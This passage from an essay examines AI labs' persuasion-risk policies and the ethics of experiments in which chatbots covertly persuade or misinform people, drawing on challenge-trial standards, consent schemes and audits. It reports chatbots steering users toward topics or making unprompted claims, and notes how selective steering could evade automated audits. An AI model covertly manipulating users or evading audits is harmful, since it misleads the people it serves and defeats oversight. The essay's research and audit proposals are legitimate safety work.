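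In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the trial version with its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks three categories of risk, none of them persuasion. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion when OpenAI stopped evaluating it specifically. OpenAI said it would instead handle the risk through measures including its published rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

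Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had dropped persuasion even from the risks it was still researching. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators rather than a core risk of the model.

The decision appears to stand. In May 2026, OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published that August, the company promised to revise the framework but did not mention persuasion. In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its newer safety practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

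However, manipulation reappears in a separate OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, with influence operations and election interference as examples. It defines capability tiers for the other three risks but not for manipulation. OpenAI says its approach is at an early stage, and that monitoring after release may often be more useful than testing a model beforehand.

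OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold only because it could not rule this out. It has no threshold for manipulation, so the same uncertainty there does not trigger this precaution.

Under the present rules, no result from a persuasion experiment could trigger the kind of response that OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold did in August 2026. That month, early evidence suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the critical level for cyber capability. OpenAI imposed its strictest security on all work with the model and left many tasks paused until they met the new standard. The next month, it released GPT-6 Astra as its first model at that level (OpenAI, 2026).

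OpenAI's preference for monitoring is reasonable up to a point, because a test before release cannot show how many people an influence operation will reach. But monitoring starts only once people are using the model.

OpenAI's definition of systemic risk also doesn't fit persuasion well. It includes the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or over $1 billion in property losses, in a single incident. If a chatbot persuaded people in different towns to stop taking their heart medicine and 60 of them died over a year, it is unclear whether anyone would notice that the deaths were connected or count them as a single incident.

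### Anthropic and the wider evidence

Anthropic set no threshold for persuasion in the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which focused on weapons and on AI that could automate AI research. The company had tested persuasion on people that year by having participants rate a claim, read an argument for it written by a person or a model, and rate the claim again. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, were not significantly less persuasive than those written by people. The researchers chose emerging policy issues on which few people have firm views, so the result is weak evidence about persuasion involving entrenched beliefs or dangerous falsehoods.

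Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to assess risks including harmful manipulation. The three companies have no common test or numerical limit for that risk.

The International AI Safety Report, an expert review published in February 2026, concluded that in experiments, AI-written content can change beliefs as effectively as human-written content. It also found that people were using AI for manipulation in the real world, but not yet widely. A company cannot estimate harm from those two findings alone, because it would also need to know how persuasion works with the people and topics that experiments leave out.

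### Rules borrowed from infection trials

Sen and colleagues suggest how researchers might justify some of the missing experiments. They adapt the standards for medical challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers, and offer their version as a starting point for discussion.

In a hypothetical study, a chatbot tells 250 consenting adults that a common, approved food colouring damages memory. The researchers correct half of them immediately and the rest a week later, to learn how long a false health belief lasts when nobody corrects it. The false belief would probably do little harm, since people can easily avoid a colouring, but it is closer to real health misinformation than a quiz answer is.

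The scientific case for the study is strong because no published experiment has measured this. The study would still need a precise hypothesis and enough participants to test it. Its result should also be able to change a decision. For example, if most of the belief lasted the week, a company could no longer assume that false health beliefs fade by themselves, and might test its models more strictly.

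Sen and colleagues want researchers to try simulations, archives and small controlled studies first. Simulated people are a poor substitute, since some of them are persuaded more easily by repetition than by argument. It would be more useful to find people whom a commercial chatbot has already misinformed by accident and ask what they believed before someone corrected them. Such people would be hard to find and their memories might be unreliable, but an ethics board could reasonably ask the team to try this before misleading more people.

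Sen and colleagues want persuasion researchers to minimise risk by controlling how often, how intensely and for how long people encounter false claims, much as doctors control a dose of virus. They suggest that seeing one mild falsehood once might raise no major ethical issue, but that repeated, emotionally charged lies would be unethical.

However, persuasion has no standard unit of dose. Ten minutes with a chatbot could leave one person unmoved and frighten another. Repetition also did not clearly increase the effect in the eight-week experiment on basic income by Velez and colleagues. The colouring team could start with 20 people and a one-day delay, but a safe result would not guarantee that a one-week delay was safe.

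Doctors can also watch for a fever without making it worse, but asking people every day whether they believe the colouring is dangerous might strengthen the belief or reveal the purpose of the study.

The analogy is weakest on treatment. Doctors can choose an infection they know how to treat, and can usually tell when a volunteer has recovered. Researchers have not agreed on how to judge whether a corrective debriefing has worked, and some participants might say they no longer held the belief but still avoid the colouring. A team could require each person to return to within five points of their starting belief, but nobody has established what to do for those who don't.

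**Third-party risk.** Researchers could not isolate the colouring study's participants, who might warn their families. If each of the 125 people awaiting correction convinced an average of 0.2 others, and each of those convinced another 0.2, about 31 outsiders would eventually believe the claim:

125 × 0.2 / (1 − 0.2) ≈ 31

One popular social media post could make that figure far too low. Asking participants to keep the conversation private might help, but it could also make them suspicious. The researchers could protect real manufacturers by inventing a colouring, but participants would then never see its name on a label and might forget the claim sooner than one about a real colouring.

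Sen and colleagues recommend consulting the people a study may affect, with more consultation for riskier research. Members of the public could help the colouring team judge which falsehoods are tolerable and how a correction should sound. But people recruited from a national survey panel are hardly a community, and nobody is entitled to speak for the relatives and friends who might hear the claim.

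These standards would improve the study but would not settle whether it should go ahead. A board could approve it if members thought it acceptable for participants to believe something false about a colouring for a week. The same standards would rule out telling diabetics that insulin is poisonous, because a participant might believe it and die before the correction.

### Consent to unspecified persuasion

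To study covert persuasion, researchers could ask people months ahead to accept that an AI may try to change their minds at some point, without telling them the topic or the date. The eight-week experiment came close to this, since participants received a general warning and had a month of ordinary use before the persuasion began.

A stronger version would let participants exclude subjects such as their health, religion or family. It would also cap the possible harm and let an independent monitor read the conversations and stop the study. Participants could then limit the risks they accept, even though they could not weigh every risk in advance.

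Researchers could randomly vary the delay between consent and persuasion. If a conversation in the twelfth week changed minds more than one in the first, participants had probably become less guarded. The comparison would help estimate how much the warning given at consent had distorted the result. Reminding participants that they were still in the study would be fairer to them, but each reminder might make them more guarded again.

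This kind of consent covers only people who give it, so it would not have helped much on r/ChangeMyView, where anyone could read and answer the bots. When studies cannot obtain individual consent, Sen and colleagues suggest asking the platform or its moderators for permission. They also recommend public notices and easy ways to opt out. They do not regard accepting a website's terms as meaningful consent to research.

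A forum might agree to a trial in which undisclosed AI accounts posted only accurate arguments, never invented identities, and appeared at unannounced times over six months. Members could vote on the plan and opt out of replies from the accounts. Those who objected to reading the posts at all would still have to stay away from the forum, which would be a loss if they value it.

Moderators should have the power to refuse a study, but their permission is weaker than a participant's consent. They may not represent people who rarely post, and nobody can be sure who counts as a member. Consulting them before the study begins is still likely to expose problems that a university committee would miss.

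### Auditing chatbots without misleading anyone

Independent auditors could look for signs of covert persuasion without experimenting on people's beliefs. They could regularly ask commercial chatbots the same questions, some political and some ordinary, and check for unexplained changes in the answers. Such an audit could have detected Grok's unprompted claims about South Africa within hours.

Subtle steering would take longer to find. The assistant in the eight-week experiment brought up basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations. If auditors held 100 similar conversations, they would have a 97 per cent chance of seeing it bring up the topic at least once. They would then need many more conversations to show that the assistant was favouring one side and not just answering a question about the economy.

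If a company steered only one user in 100, selected at random, the rate would fall to about 0.034 per cent. Auditors would need roughly 8,800 conversations, each from a different account, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one example. A company that selected users by their personal history could evade detection by automated accounts. Auditors would then need conversations donated by real users, or direct access to the company's instructions and training records.

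Audits would still be useful because they measure how often persuasion is attempted, which laboratory experiments usually fix in advance. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would need overt persuasion to have much effect, and overt persuasion is the easiest kind for auditors to detect. But an audit cannot show whether a particular answer changed anyone's mind, so it would not replace experiments on people.

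### Whether researchers should be allowed to do more

The best argument for allowing more testing is that campaigns and intelligence services can already run such tests in private. If universities avoid the same questions, hostile actors may learn which methods work while regulators and the public do not. Companies will also keep basing safety thresholds on evidence about petitions and small bonuses.

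On this view, refusing a study also harms people, though nobody can identify them in advance. Holding a false belief about a food colouring for a week, then being carefully corrected, is a small burden compared with the harm that a well-designed safeguard might prevent among millions of users. Adults are allowed to take much greater risks in medical trials for the benefit of strangers, so forbidding this one seems inconsistent.

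The argument that someone else will do harmful research anyway is persuasive only when the result would help defenders do something they could not otherwise do. Without that condition, it would excuse almost anything. By measuring how long a false belief lasts, researchers could learn how soon a company must correct users after a chatbot misinforms them. But finding the most effective way to make patients distrust their doctors would mainly help people who want to cause that distrust.

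Opponents can reply that the people this research is meant to guard against can learn from its published findings. A propagandist can use a successful method immediately, while a defence may take years to build. Akbulut and colleagues made their testing materials public so that others could adopt their methods, which is good scientific practice but becomes harder to justify as the methods become more dangerous. Their manipulative instructions had little effect on people's actions, so publishing them probably revealed little that a propagandist could use. Researchers who did find a powerful method would face a harder choice. They could publish the size of the effect and withhold the instructions, but other scientists would then struggle to check the result.

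The other serious objection is that deception damages trust in all researchers. The team that deceives people gets a publication, but other researchers then face suspicion when they ask the public to take part in studies. Sen and colleagues discuss a case from software in which University of Minnesota researchers submitted deliberately flawed code to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, to see whether reviewers would catch it. In response, the project's maintainers banned contributions from the whole university in 2021, including from people who had nothing to do with the study. If people came to believe that universities routinely use chatbots to deceive them about health, they might avoid a chatbot that gave sound vaccine advice or refuse to join a medical trial.

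That objection is strongest for experiments on people who never agreed to them. Volunteers who chose their own limits and were promptly corrected would have less reason to feel betrayed, though some still might. The worry that the research could teach propagandists depends more on what an experiment studies than on whether its subjects consented, since a dangerous method is just as dangerous if volunteers helped to discover it.

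There is a reasonable case for extending research first to mild falsehoods that are corrected after a short delay, tested on adults who have agreed in advance to persuasion without being told the details. Before allowing a longer delay or a more consequential claim, boards could require teams to report every participant who remained misled, as well as the average effect. The case for covert experiments on public forums is much weaker unless the forum agrees. Even with a volunteer's consent, it would be indefensible to test a falsehood that could kill someone within a day, such as the claim that insulin is poisonous.
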